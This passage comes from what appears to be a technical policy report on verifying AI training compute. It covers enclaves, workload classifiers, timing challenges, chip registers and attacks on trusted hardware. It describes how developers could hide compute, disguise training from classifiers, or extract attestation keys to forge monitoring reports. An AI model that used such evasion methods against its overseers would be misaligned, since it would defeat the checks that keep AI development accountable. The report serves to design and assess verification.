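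Ge and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2-medium and RoBERTa-large, on several tasks. The checks made training 4.4% to 14.9% slower than the same private training without them. Training entirely inside the CPU enclave was 8.0 to 9.2 times slower than on a GPU. At that speed, repeating a tenth of the steps would keep the CPU busy for most of the run, so the system repeats them in the background while the GPU continues training. They also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so the GPU has less data to send.

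The guarantee allows for a few falsified steps. Ge and colleagues tried three ways to cheat on up to 50 steps and found that the results improved by less than one percentage point on most tasks, and never by more than 2.3 points. They don't claim to have tested every strategy. They calculated that a developer who used those steps to expose one particular person could, in the worst case, weaken the privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds.

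The same arrangement could also report compute, since the enclave has the model's size and the number of training steps and could calculate the FLOP with the standard formula. The report would cover only the model being checked, not any other work the GPU is free to do. Ge and colleagues describe a cheating developer who trains a second model without noise and uses it to improve the official one. The GPU also holds the data and weights in readable form, so the design suits a developer that owns its machines better than one that rents them.

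For large models, an enclave would have to check small pieces of each training step or use a protected accelerator to do the checking, because a CPU server would take too long to repeat whole steps. One step of the hypothetical run, with 15 million tokens, takes 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so a CPU server that performed 10^13 FLOP/s would need 42 days to repeat it.

### Certifying test results

A regulator could also set a threshold for something other than compute, such as a minimum score on a safety test. The test's author might want to keep the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for this case.

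The developer and the auditor first check the enclave's attestation. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result with hashes of the model and the test. Neither side sees what the other sent. Another enclave can later run the model for customers and prove that it is the same model that passed the test.

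The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon cloud service that protects CPUs but not accelerators. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 500 prompts from each of three tests, then repeated this without an enclave, both on CPUs and on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 CPU cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
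| 8 CPU cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| L40S accelerator, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The model ran only 10% slower in the enclave than on the same number of unprotected cores. The enclave more than doubled the cost, however, because the researchers had to rent a larger machine and half of its cores did not work on the test. Each token cost 48 times as much in the enclave as on the accelerator. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary compares an unprotected CPU with the accelerator. A test that produced a million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with 83 minutes and $1.20 on the accelerator. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected accelerators to have an overhead of about five times.

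The enclave's limited memory also affected the result, because the researchers had to round the model's weights to four bits each to make it fit. The rounded model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, compared with 58.9% for the more precise version on the accelerator. It scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on an unprotected CPU, so the enclave itself did not cause the drop. The protocol can prove that a rounded model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. If the pass mark had been 55%, the enclave would have certified that the model failed, even though the original passed.

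### Certifying training data

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype that links a finished model to the code and data used to train it. Mithril Security built AICert with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that Mithril was among the companies working on signed training records.

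AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found on most server motherboards. The TPM records measurements of the machine's software as it starts, then adds hashes of the training instructions, the data and the finished weights, and signs the record. The record is also meant to include the amount of compute used.

The method works with ordinary accelerators because a TPM only records what the machine loaded. Unlike an enclave, a TPM does not encrypt memory, so it doesn't hide the model from the operator. The prototype used a virtual TPM, which the cloud company provides in software, so a verifier would have to trust that company too.

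When Aguirre and Millet announced AICert in July 2024, it could certify only fine-tuning runs that used public data and ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. No outside party had audited it. They planned to support Azure's confidential accelerators next.

Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use the certificate to confirm that a model's training involved no copyrighted material or hidden backdoors. The hash alone is not enough for this, because it only identifies the data. Someone still has to search the data for banned material, and the prototype did not try to detect data that an attacker had poisoned. If the developer wanted to keep the data secret, the search would have to run inside an enclave, using a program that both sides had approved.

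## Computation the enclave does not see

A developer could truthfully report "not above" for every run it declares and still have trained a model over the threshold, because the reports cover only the work that someone chose to run under an enclave's supervision. Gloria Z separates this problem, completeness, from accuracy, which requires only that each report describe its own workload truthfully. A set of reports is complete if the computation missing from it is too small to matter, so the verifier needs an upper limit on the missing amount. She lists completeness among the problems with "no settled design".

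### Where computation goes missing

Computation the enclave does not see can run on chips the verifier knows about, in a second virtual machine or outside confidential mode, or on undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues treat detecting each kind as a separate task, because checking a known data centre requires instruments inside it, while a secret one has to be searched for. They warn that a small violation of each kind could add up to a large one, and suggest limiting each to half the overall threshold.

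A developer can also split a run among several sites, each of which stays below the computation threshold. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. The hypothetical model is 40 times larger, but the methods are improving quickly. He also describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold. A customer could avoid the warning by renting from several companies. Splitting a run over time, with long pauses between the parts, creates the same difficulty. In both cases, the count of computation has to follow the model's weights from one place or period to the next.

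A developer can give a small model some of a large model's abilities without hiding any computation, by training it on the large model's answers. This technique is called distillation. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of the hypothetical model's answers would take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/750 of the computation in the original run. The developer could report every operation and stay far below every threshold. Only a rule about where training data comes from would cover this case.

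### How large a hidden share matters

Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, each performing 10^15 FLOP/s. Together they perform 10^19 FLOP/s, so 1% of their capacity is 10^17 FLOP/s. At that rate, the strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty takes:

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

She rounds this to about 100 days. The calculation assumes that the hidden chips run at their peak rate. At 40% utilisation, as in the hypothetical run, they would need 289 days.

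The same reasoning gives a general formula. In a data centre with N chips, each with a peak rate of R FLOP/s, a hidden share h can perform h × N × R × t FLOP during the t seconds between two inspections. To keep this below the threshold T, the share must satisfy:

h < T ÷ (N × R × t)

| Threshold | 10,000 chips, inspection every 30 days | 10,000 chips, every 90 days | 100,000 chips, every 90 days |
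|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's draft) | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 39% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | Any share | Any share | 13% |

"Any share" means that the whole data centre could not reach the threshold in the time. A verifier can therefore use crude checks when the threshold is high and the site is small, but needs very precise ones for MIRI's limit at a large site. If the chips can run 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, every percentage in the table halves. A developer with ten such sites could hide a little computation at each, so the allowance per site would have to be a tenth as large.

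The formula also assumes that each inspection reveals any hidden run since the previous inspection. If an inspection can miss a run that the developer has paused, t has to cover the whole period in which the run could continue.

### Accounting for chip-hours and power

The most direct check compares the time the chips spent working with the time the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues propose calculating the second figure like this:

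Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The verifier has to assume the highest utilisation it thinks the developer could have achieved, because a lower figure would let the developer pass off hidden work as inefficiency. Suppose the developer hid nothing, and the hypothetical run used 25 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the verifier thought 50% was possible, the declared run would account for only 20 million of them. At 50% utilisation, the other 5 million could have performed 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the limit in MIRI's draft.

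A developer could also overstate the declared work to hide other computation, so the check depends on confirming that the declared work took place. One way to do this is to rerun random samples of the work.

Power use gives an independent estimate that doesn't rely on the developer's software. The number of operations is the power drawn, multiplied at each moment by the operations the chip performs per joule of energy, and added up over time:

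Operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

P is the power in watts and E is the number of operations per joule. P is easy to measure, but E depends on the number format, how often the chip fetches data from memory, the clock speed and the temperature. Baker and colleagues note that an AI chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, and that the relationship between utilisation and power is complex. They think a verifier could model this relationship with small errors for one known type of workload, but the verifier may not know which type the chip is running.

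The weather can change throughput by as much as the hidden computation in question. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that its throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day when it trained Llama 3. In Gloria Z's example, 1% of the chips is enough to pass MIRI's threshold in four months. If Lucid's power measurements reach the 10% accuracy it hopes for, a developer could still perform 10^24 FLOP undetected in under 12 days.

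Power monitoring works better as a way to find large undeclared sites. Ansari cites BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, whose training consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or a steady 150 kilowatts. Frontier runs draw many times more. Infrared images can also show the heat from a data centre. But climate simulations and other scientific computing produce similar loads, and in April 2026 Ansari found no published study that measured how often power monitoring would mistake them for AI training.

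A facility's electricity meter shows roughly how large the developer's operation is and when a big run starts and stops, but very little about the model. Faster measurements on individual chips are more useful to the verifier but also riskier for the developer.

### Recognising training from its traces

A workload classifier is a program that learns to tell training from other work by the effects each has on the hardware. According to Ansari, classifiers trained on records from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The classifiers used measurements such as power, network traffic and memory bandwidth. He added in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

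Two groups have since done so. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used a classifier based on nine readings that Nvidia's management software provides once a second, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and the amount of memory in use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and non-AI programs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier on the disguised runs.

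Across the whole collection, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. These are good figures for a single chip, but false alarms add up in a data centre. If 9,900 of 10,000 chips were running inference and 100 were secretly training, one round of readings would flag about 303 of the inference chips and 99 of the training chips. The verifier could raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more training.

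The more important test measured how well the classifier recognised a type of disguise that had been left out of its training. On average it recognised 95.2% of the disguised work, or 92.2% when the tests included evaders who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. In the hardest cases it detected between 43% and 87%. Training on several chips at once was easier to recognise, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%, because traffic between the chips provides extra evidence. That is encouraging for large runs, although these tests used at most eight chips in one server.

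Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defender has a lasting advantage because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as merely processing it. A developer can spread this work out or mix it with other work, but this slows training.

Evaders who knew the classifier's internals escaped detection by the version they had studied up to 94% of the time. This complicates a monitoring scheme in which the developer reads every program before it enters the enclave. The verifier would want to keep the classifier secret, but the developer would want proof that it leaked nothing. One compromise would be to run the secret classifier in an enclave, inside an outer program that both sides had read and that released only the answer "training" or "not training".

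The readings contain no weights, data or code, though a rival could get some idea of a model's size from the amount of memory in use. The readings are useless if the operator can falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari require hardware that protects them at their source, signs them afresh for each check, and attests the classifier.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. They recorded the current in five-second windows, taking ten million samples a second. They tested 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

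They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing each with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifiers caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule designed for the fourth disguise raised its detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. In Gloria Z's example, this would extend the 116 days to between 161 and 377.

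A disguise that fooled the classifier once might fool it every time, so repeated readings would not necessarily catch it. All the recordings also came from a single chip. A scheme based on such probes would need a probe beside every accelerator it covered, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably have to monitor the hardware on site continuously.

The probe could also expose much more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover the architecture and weights of neural networks. A developer would have good reason to refuse a probe unless its raw recordings stayed inside a sealed device that reported only the classification.

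### Timed challenges

A verifier who trusts neither the readings nor the firmware can give a chip a task and time the answer. If the chip is secretly doing other work, the answer should come late. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of task on an Nvidia H100 and on the older, smaller T4.

Three of the tasks keep the chip's circuits busy. The first is a search for an input whose hash falls below a set value, which the chip can only do by trial and error. The second is a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result, so extra circuits can't speed it up. The third uses large matrix multiplications, which occupy the same Tensor Cores that AI training uses. When language models ran on the same chip, all three tasks took longer, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

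The verifier also has to check the answers without repeating all the work. For a matrix multiplication A × B = C, it picks a random list r of zeros and ones and tests whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

A wrong C passes this test at most half the time, so the chance that it passes five rounds is at most 1 in 32. The matrices in the H100 experiment had 32,768 rows and columns. Multiplying two of them takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, while five rounds of checking take about 3.2 × 10^10, or 2,200 times fewer. Chips round their results, so the test has to allow a small difference or use whole-number arithmetic.

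The fourth task tests the chip's memory. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments they sent the chip a nonce, and it had to calculate a hash that drew on scattered parts of the data. If the data had moved to the server's ordinary memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, a delay they could still detect over a network. Loading a language model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out of the chip's memory, which they detected from the delay.

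The computing tasks used extra power and slowed legitimate work because they had to run continuously. The memory test ran only at random moments and had almost no effect on speed, but it tied up 60 gigabytes. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes, so this test is better suited to a chip that the operator claims is idle than to one with declared work. Gloria Z suggests using the declared model's own weights as the test data. A quick answer would then show that the weights were on the chip, though it would not rule out other work in the remaining memory.

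Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would raise a false alarm or miss hidden work, and they left the exact time limits for each type of hardware to future research. Their method can identify a chip's model but not the individual chip, which is a serious limitation in a data centre full of identical chips. They also warn that response times could reveal something about the developer's other work. Random delays would hide this but make the test less sensitive.

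### Registers of chips and their locations

None of these checks covers a chip that the verifier doesn't know exists. Every advanced accelerator could be tracked if it received an identity at the factory and a register recorded each owner until the chip was destroyed. Ansari considers this practical because so few factories can make such chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could make the relevant generations. As a further check, customs records can reveal shipments through unexpected countries.

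The register must account for all but a small number of chips. If M chips are missing for t seconds, they can perform M × R × t FLOP. At R = 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, 317 chips could reach the EU's threshold in a year and 32 could reach MIRI's. These figures assume that the chips are connected and run at full speed, so the true numbers would be higher, but still far fewer than the 16,384 chips of the hypothetical run.

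A register also needs a way to confirm that a chip is where its owner says. One method is to send the chip a random number from a server at a known location and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

Distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Each extra millisecond of delay in the network or the chip adds 150 kilometres to this limit. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless another device can sign with the chip's key. Several servers can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

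The location check could show that a chip had probably not left a country or region, but not which building it was in or what it was doing. This benefits the developer, because the register and the location check reveal the size and whereabouts of its fleet but nothing about its models. A state might worry that an enemy could target these locations. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk.

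### Report or stay off

All these methods search for hidden work on chips that can run any workload. The alternative is to build chips that stop working unless they report regularly. An accelerator outside confidential mode or in an undeclared data centre would then soon stop working, so the verifier would no longer have to find it in time. The verifier's main task would be to make sure that every usable chip had this restriction.

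Baker and colleagues call chips of this kind compliance-locked, and suggest enforcing the rule with licences that the verifier renews only for chips that report. The lock would have to control the whole chip from startup, so an optional setting such as Nvidia's confidential mode would not be enough. The firmware would also have to prevent the owner from deleting records or running unrecorded work.

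The length of the licence determines how much a diverted chip can compute before it stops. If all 10,000 chips in Gloria Z's example stopped reporting at once, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. With weekly licences, they could perform 6 × 10^24 FLOP before the licences expired. A treaty with MIRI's threshold would therefore need licences that lasted about a day, or ones that allowed a fixed number of operations, as in Petrie's security blocks.

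Chips may also keep computing after their licences expire. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. Ten thousand such chips would together have the same capacity as the hidden 1% in Gloria Z's calculation, so they could still reach 10^24 FLOP in 116 days.

The rule would apply only to chips built with the lock. Baker and colleagues expect that introducing it would require inspectors to find chip factories, to make sure new chips have the lock, and perhaps also to find older clusters without it. Until those older chips wear out or become too slow, the verifier would still need registers, power monitoring and inspections to keep track of them. The lock must also withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip. A flaw in its circuits could mean replacing millions of accelerators, because a software update usually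 cannot repair hardware.

Whoever issues the licences can also withhold them to shut down another country's data centres. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details. Baker and colleagues suggest a weaker arrangement in which the developer's side issues its own licences from a few known chips, while the verifier watches all communication with those chips. The verifier would then know about every licence but could not block any. Baker and colleagues also recommend keeping spare licensing chips in secure storage, since an attacker who sabotaged the few in use could halt every data centre that depended on them.

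## What the owner of the hardware can break

An attestation can be trusted only if its signing key stays inside the chip. The company being monitored often owns the chips and the building, so it can open a server whenever it likes. Chip makers did not design commercial enclaves to withstand an owner with that access. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors, in one case without opening the server.

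### Whom the vendors defend against

Commercial enclaves protect a customer from privileged system software such as the hypervisor (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026). An enclave separates the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). A company that trains a model in its own data centre both runs the chip and controls the data, and it may want the enclave's report on the training run to be wrong.

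Intel's and AMD's threat models exclude attacks that tap the connection between processor and memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues conclude in *TEE.fail* that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". A verifier who trusted the data centre's owner that much would have little need for an enclave. Gu and colleagues found that the threat model for Nvidia's accelerators inherits the assumptions of Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, so the same problem applies. Research prototypes often make the same exclusion. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of AI models, excludes both memory taps and swapped GPUs.

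Gloria Z argues that all of these attacks are in scope under a treaty, because the adversary is a state that may have had access to the data centre before monitoring began and can use its intelligence services.

### Lost secrets and false reports

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means outsiders cannot read protected data, from integrity, which means nobody has tampered with a computation or its result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the main properties a trusted computer can offer. In monitoring, a confidentiality failure may let someone copy the developer's weights, data or code, while an integrity failure gives the verifier a false report.

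A developer that owns its machines loses nothing if the owner can read their memory, but the verifier might, for example if it had placed a secret workload classifier there. A leak is a much greater risk to a developer that rents its machines, because another company owns them.

An attack that only reads memory can still lead to false reports if that memory contains the signing key, because the attacker can then use the key to sign them.

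### Leaks through the processor's behaviour

Some attacks need only software. Gloria Z cites Spectre and Foreshadow, which let one program read another's protected memory, and Plundervolt, which leaked keys through controls for tuning a processor's voltage and speed. Vendors could patch these flaws, but she notes that some of the features involved make processors faster and would be hard to give up.

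Most such attacks threaten confidentiality. The security blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights, in its timeline of enclave flaws. The attacks on AMD's enclaves through performance counters also revealed secrets. The blog describes CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat the integrity of AMD's SEV-SNP. Such a flaw could corrupt a FLOP count while the attestation stayed valid, because the attestation describes only the software that the machine loaded.

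Researchers have spent fewer years scrutinizing accelerators than CPUs. Gu and colleagues cite research on Nvidia GPUs that covers electromagnetic emissions, shared caches, weak isolation between parts of a divided GPU, and injected code. Leaks between customers matter little on a cluster used by a single developer, but injected code could matter to the verifier on any cluster.

### Taps on the memory bus

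An interposer is a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot and gives access to the traffic between memory and processor. Chuang and colleagues write that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Theirs cost less than $1,000, and they say a hobbyist could build it from second-hand parts.

Researchers published three attacks of this type in 2025. The times for two of them come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves. The table also includes an attack from 2026 that needs no interposer.

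| Finding | What the attacker needs | Reported cost and time | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical access to an Intel server with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 and 45 minutes | A key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access to an Intel or AMD server with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000, about 15 minutes | On Intel, a key that signs SGX and TDX attestations; on AMD, secrets from inside a virtual machine |
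| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical access to the server | "Low-cost", according to the paper's title | Secrets from protected memory |
| Shen and Qin, May 2026 | Full control of the software and firmware of a server with an AMD Milan processor | No special hardware | The root secret behind the chip's attestations |

On Intel machines, TEE.fail compromises both confidentiality and attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked machines that had every security update installed and Intel's highest trust rating. According to the forum post, they then forged an attestation with nonsense measurements, and it passed verification at that same rating. On AMD machines, they extracted a signing key that belonged to a program inside the virtual machine, not the key that signs AMD's attestations. This breaches confidentiality, but it leads to false reports only if the verifier relies on the program's key.

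The vendors have not offered a fix. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel also considers them out of scope, and told the researchers that a microcode update (a change to the processor's internal software) could not alter the circuit that encrypts memory. Server processors use weaker memory encryption than Intel's earlier desktop version of SGX, a change made to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

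### An accelerator's report from another computer

None of these attacks took a key from an Nvidia accelerator, but Chuang and colleagues showed that a forged CPU attestation also undermines the accelerator's report. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI programs without enclave protection, while the checks on both the CPU and the GPU passed.

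The confidential virtual machine on the CPU normally confirms the connection between the CPU and the accelerator, and could run the program that detects when an accelerator leaves confidential mode. If the developer can forge the CPU's attestation, the verifier can no longer tell whether that program is running. A register of accelerators would reveal a report borrowed from another accelerator if that accelerator appeared twice or belonged to another site, but it could not show which computer each accelerator was connected to.

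An accelerator that signed its own FLOP count would remove some of this dependence on the CPU, but no current Nvidia chip does so in confidential mode. The accelerator would then need its own protection against probes. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the Blackwell-generation B100 encrypts its own memory, unlike the H100. Encryption alone may not be enough, since the Intel and AMD servers in these attacks encrypted their memory too.

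### Key extraction by software alone

In May 2026, Shen and Qin (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*) used software alone to extract the root secret from an AMD EPYC Milan processor, part of AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD's attestation key had seemed safer than Intel's in 2025 because the TEE.fail attack had not extracted it.

AMD had tried to limit the damage from flaws in old firmware by giving each firmware version its own signing key. The chip starts with the root secret and hashes it repeatedly, and newer firmware receives a value from an earlier point in the chain:

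K_(v−1) = H(K_v)

Here K_v is the secret for version v and H is the hash function. Anyone who has K_5 can calculate K_4 but not K_6, so an attacker who breaks version 5 cannot sign as version 6. Every version's secret is derived from the root secret. With it, Shen and Qin could forge valid attestations for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released, and no update can make the chip's reports trustworthy again.

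The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to change its stored firmware. Both are hard for a cloud customer to get, but the owner of a data centre already has them. The attack would leave a seal on the case intact, and the owner might be able to automate it across many servers. Shen and Qin reported their findings to AMD in January and April 2026. AMD acknowledged the first flaw, asked them to keep it secret until 12 May, and issued a security notice.

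Their result covers only AMD's Milan processors, so a verifier could refuse to register them. It would then have to trust that later generations protect the root secret better, and Shen and Qin note that AMD publishes nothing about how that protection works.

### One stolen key or a broken scheme

Each Intel or AMD processor normally signs with its own key, so stealing one key does not reveal the others. But if the verifier accepts an attestation from any genuine processor, the owner can use one stolen key to fake any number of compliant machines. The verifier can prevent this by keeping a register of individual chips. The owner can then falsify only the reports of the chip the key came from, because, as Sakurai explains, the vendor's certificate ties the key to that chip's identity.

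If a CPU enclave on each of the hypothetical run's 2,048 servers counted FLOP, the developer could report less than 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10^25 by extracting the keys from 1,480 of the servers and making those servers report no work. At 15 minutes per server, extracting the keys would take about 370 hours, or just over 15 days, with one set of equipment, and a few days with several sets. This estimate leaves out the time to shut down, open and reassemble each machine, but the attack is well within the means of a company that can spend $50 million on a run. Other checks, such as measuring power use, might still reveal that the supposedly idle servers were busy.

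In the composite protocol for one-bit answers, a single enclave adds up the counts and signs the answer, so the developer could falsify the whole report by extracting one key. The range proof described earlier removes this risk because the verifier checks the sum itself. Alternatively, several parties could run the adding program on their own machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that this strengthens integrity, since one honest machine will reveal a discrepancy, but weakens confidentiality, since every extra machine that holds a secret is another place to steal it. This tradeoff may be worthwhile for a small adding program that holds only FLOP counts, but it would not be for the model's weights.

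When machines share a key, breaking into one can also expose the data on the others. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all hold the same master key, and obtained that key by breaking into one machine. In the hypothetical run, each server holds 1/64 of the model, or 12.5 gigabytes of weights. A thief who broke into one server would get only that part, unless the developer had given every server the same key to the stored weights. With that key and a copy of the encrypted files, the thief could decrypt all 800 gigabytes.

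### Patches, revocation and certificates of ownership

Patches fix many software flaws, provided the verifier stops accepting the old versions. Gloria Z thinks enclaves have many security problems but that these can be fixed, and expects years of deliberate attacks by researchers to build confidence. The memory-bus attacks count against this optimism, because the weakness they exploit lasts as long as the processor does.

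Revocation cancels a stolen key's certificate, but only after someone notices and reports the theft. A cloud customer or an honest operator would report it, but a developer that took the key from its own machine would not, and its forged attestations would look the same as real ones.

Since 2025, several projects have tried to prove that a machine is in a secure place. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for the CPU's unique identifier, and the verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. The organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Intel has proposed a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements. According to a forum post, a factory reset under this scheme gives the machine a new identifier, so attestations forged with the old one no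 longer match a current certificate.

These schemes protect customers from a stranger who runs a server at home and claims that it belongs to a cloud company. Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, which is the main case in monitoring. A certificate from the owner would add nothing, so the verifier or a neutral body would have to inspect each machine and sign its certificate, which would describe the machine only on the day of the visit. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of companies that use enclaves, already has human witnesses confirm who controls certain machines, but according to the forum post, the method does not scale.

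### Seals, cameras and sampled chips

Large cloud companies have considerable physical security. The forum post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at a Google data centre, which an outsider with an interposer would have great difficulty getting past. In monitoring, however, the guards work for the company being monitored, so the verifier has to control the cameras and seals. Seals on each server would show whether anyone had opened it, and cameras could watch the racks between visits.

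The owner still has to keep the attack secret. The forum post calls interposer attacks "loud" because they involve a chain of people who know what is happening. Opening 1,480 servers would require a team of technicians, any of whom might talk.

Inspectors can examine a random sample of servers instead of every one. As with random checks of training steps, if the owner has tampered with a share f of the servers and inspectors choose n at random, the chance that they pick at least one tampered server is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. In the example with 1,480 tampered servers, f is 72%, so a sample of three gives a 98% chance. If the owner had tampered with only 1%, inspectors would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance. Random sampling would not protect the one machine that adds up the counts well, since a sample of 100 would include it only 5% of the time. That machine needs a permanent seal and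 camera, or needs to be kept outside the developer's control.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise any tampering they see. An owner can remove an interposer after using it, so a broken seal may be better evidence than the processor itself. Laboratory examination is more useful for detecting altered silicon. Inspectors could take chips at random, cut them open and compare their circuits with the approved design. Ansari classes ordinary inspections as possible today, though they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. He cites an AI auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits, hardware checks and destructive testing of samples. The framework's designers say this level is not yet feasible.

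### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. He proposes a standard like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency combines accounts of the material with inspections, remote surveillance and environmental samples so that a violation is likely to leave evidence, but it does not try to make diversion physically impossible. Ansari divides potential cheats into three groups.

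| Adversary | Attacks Ansari expects | Standard he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding costs or reporting | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Cheating costs more than complying |
| Well-funded group outside government | Selected physical attacks, such as finding keys from a chip's power use | Cheating costs more than complying |
| State | Laboratory work on individual chips, or a backdoor added during manufacture | An attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find |

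He argues that a state's laboratory can edit or probe a single chip, but that doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. He considers supply-chain tampering the more serious threat from states because it could affect an entire production run, but that is a question of trust in the chip's makers. The standard also avoids a requirement that engineers may be unable to meet. Ansari doubts, for example, that Petrie's 40,000-transistor security blocks have room for the usual defences against power analysis and induced faults.

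The 2025 attacks weaken part of this argument. Ansari describes a company's realistic attacks as mostly logical rather than physical, but any company can afford the equipment for a physical attack, which costs less than $1,000. The figure of 370 hours suggests that interposers also scale better than laboratory work on silicon. Today's servers therefore do not meet even the standard for companies, unless seals, inspections and penalties make cheating harder or riskier.

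Inspectors may also discover tampering too late to stop a run. The hypothetical run passes 10^25 FLOP on its eighteenth day and ends on its sixty-fourth, so it is already over if an inspector finds a broken seal after three months. Gloria Z considers AI harder to govern than nuclear material, partly because anyone can copy a model and move it across a border. Evidence of tampering can justify penalties and discredit earlier reports, but it cannot bring back the copies. This delay is acceptable for threshold reports but not for a lock meant to stop a run.

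Tamper evidence is even less useful for protecting confidentiality. A verifier that discovers a forged report can discard it and demand an inspection, but a developer that discovers a theft has already lost its weights. The inspectors might be the thieves, since 15 minutes alone with a running server and an interposer could be enough to extract a key. A developer would therefore want its own staff to accompany them, and would shut down and wipe any server before letting them take a chip away.

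## Trust in the makers of chips, keys and code

Seals and cameras can show that nobody has opened a server since it arrived, but not whether the chips inside were sound when they left the factory. For that, the verifier and the developer both depend on outsiders: the vendor that designs the chip and certifies its keys, the foundry that manufactures it, and the programmers who write the firmware and monitoring code. Nvidia, for example, designs its accelerators in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

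### What each side has to believe

The verifier needs true reports and the developer needs its secrets to stay secret, so they rely on the same suppliers for different things.

| Supplier or part | What the verifier must believe | What the developer must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, as designer | The chip measures software truthfully, and no hidden function can change the result | No hidden function can read protected memory |
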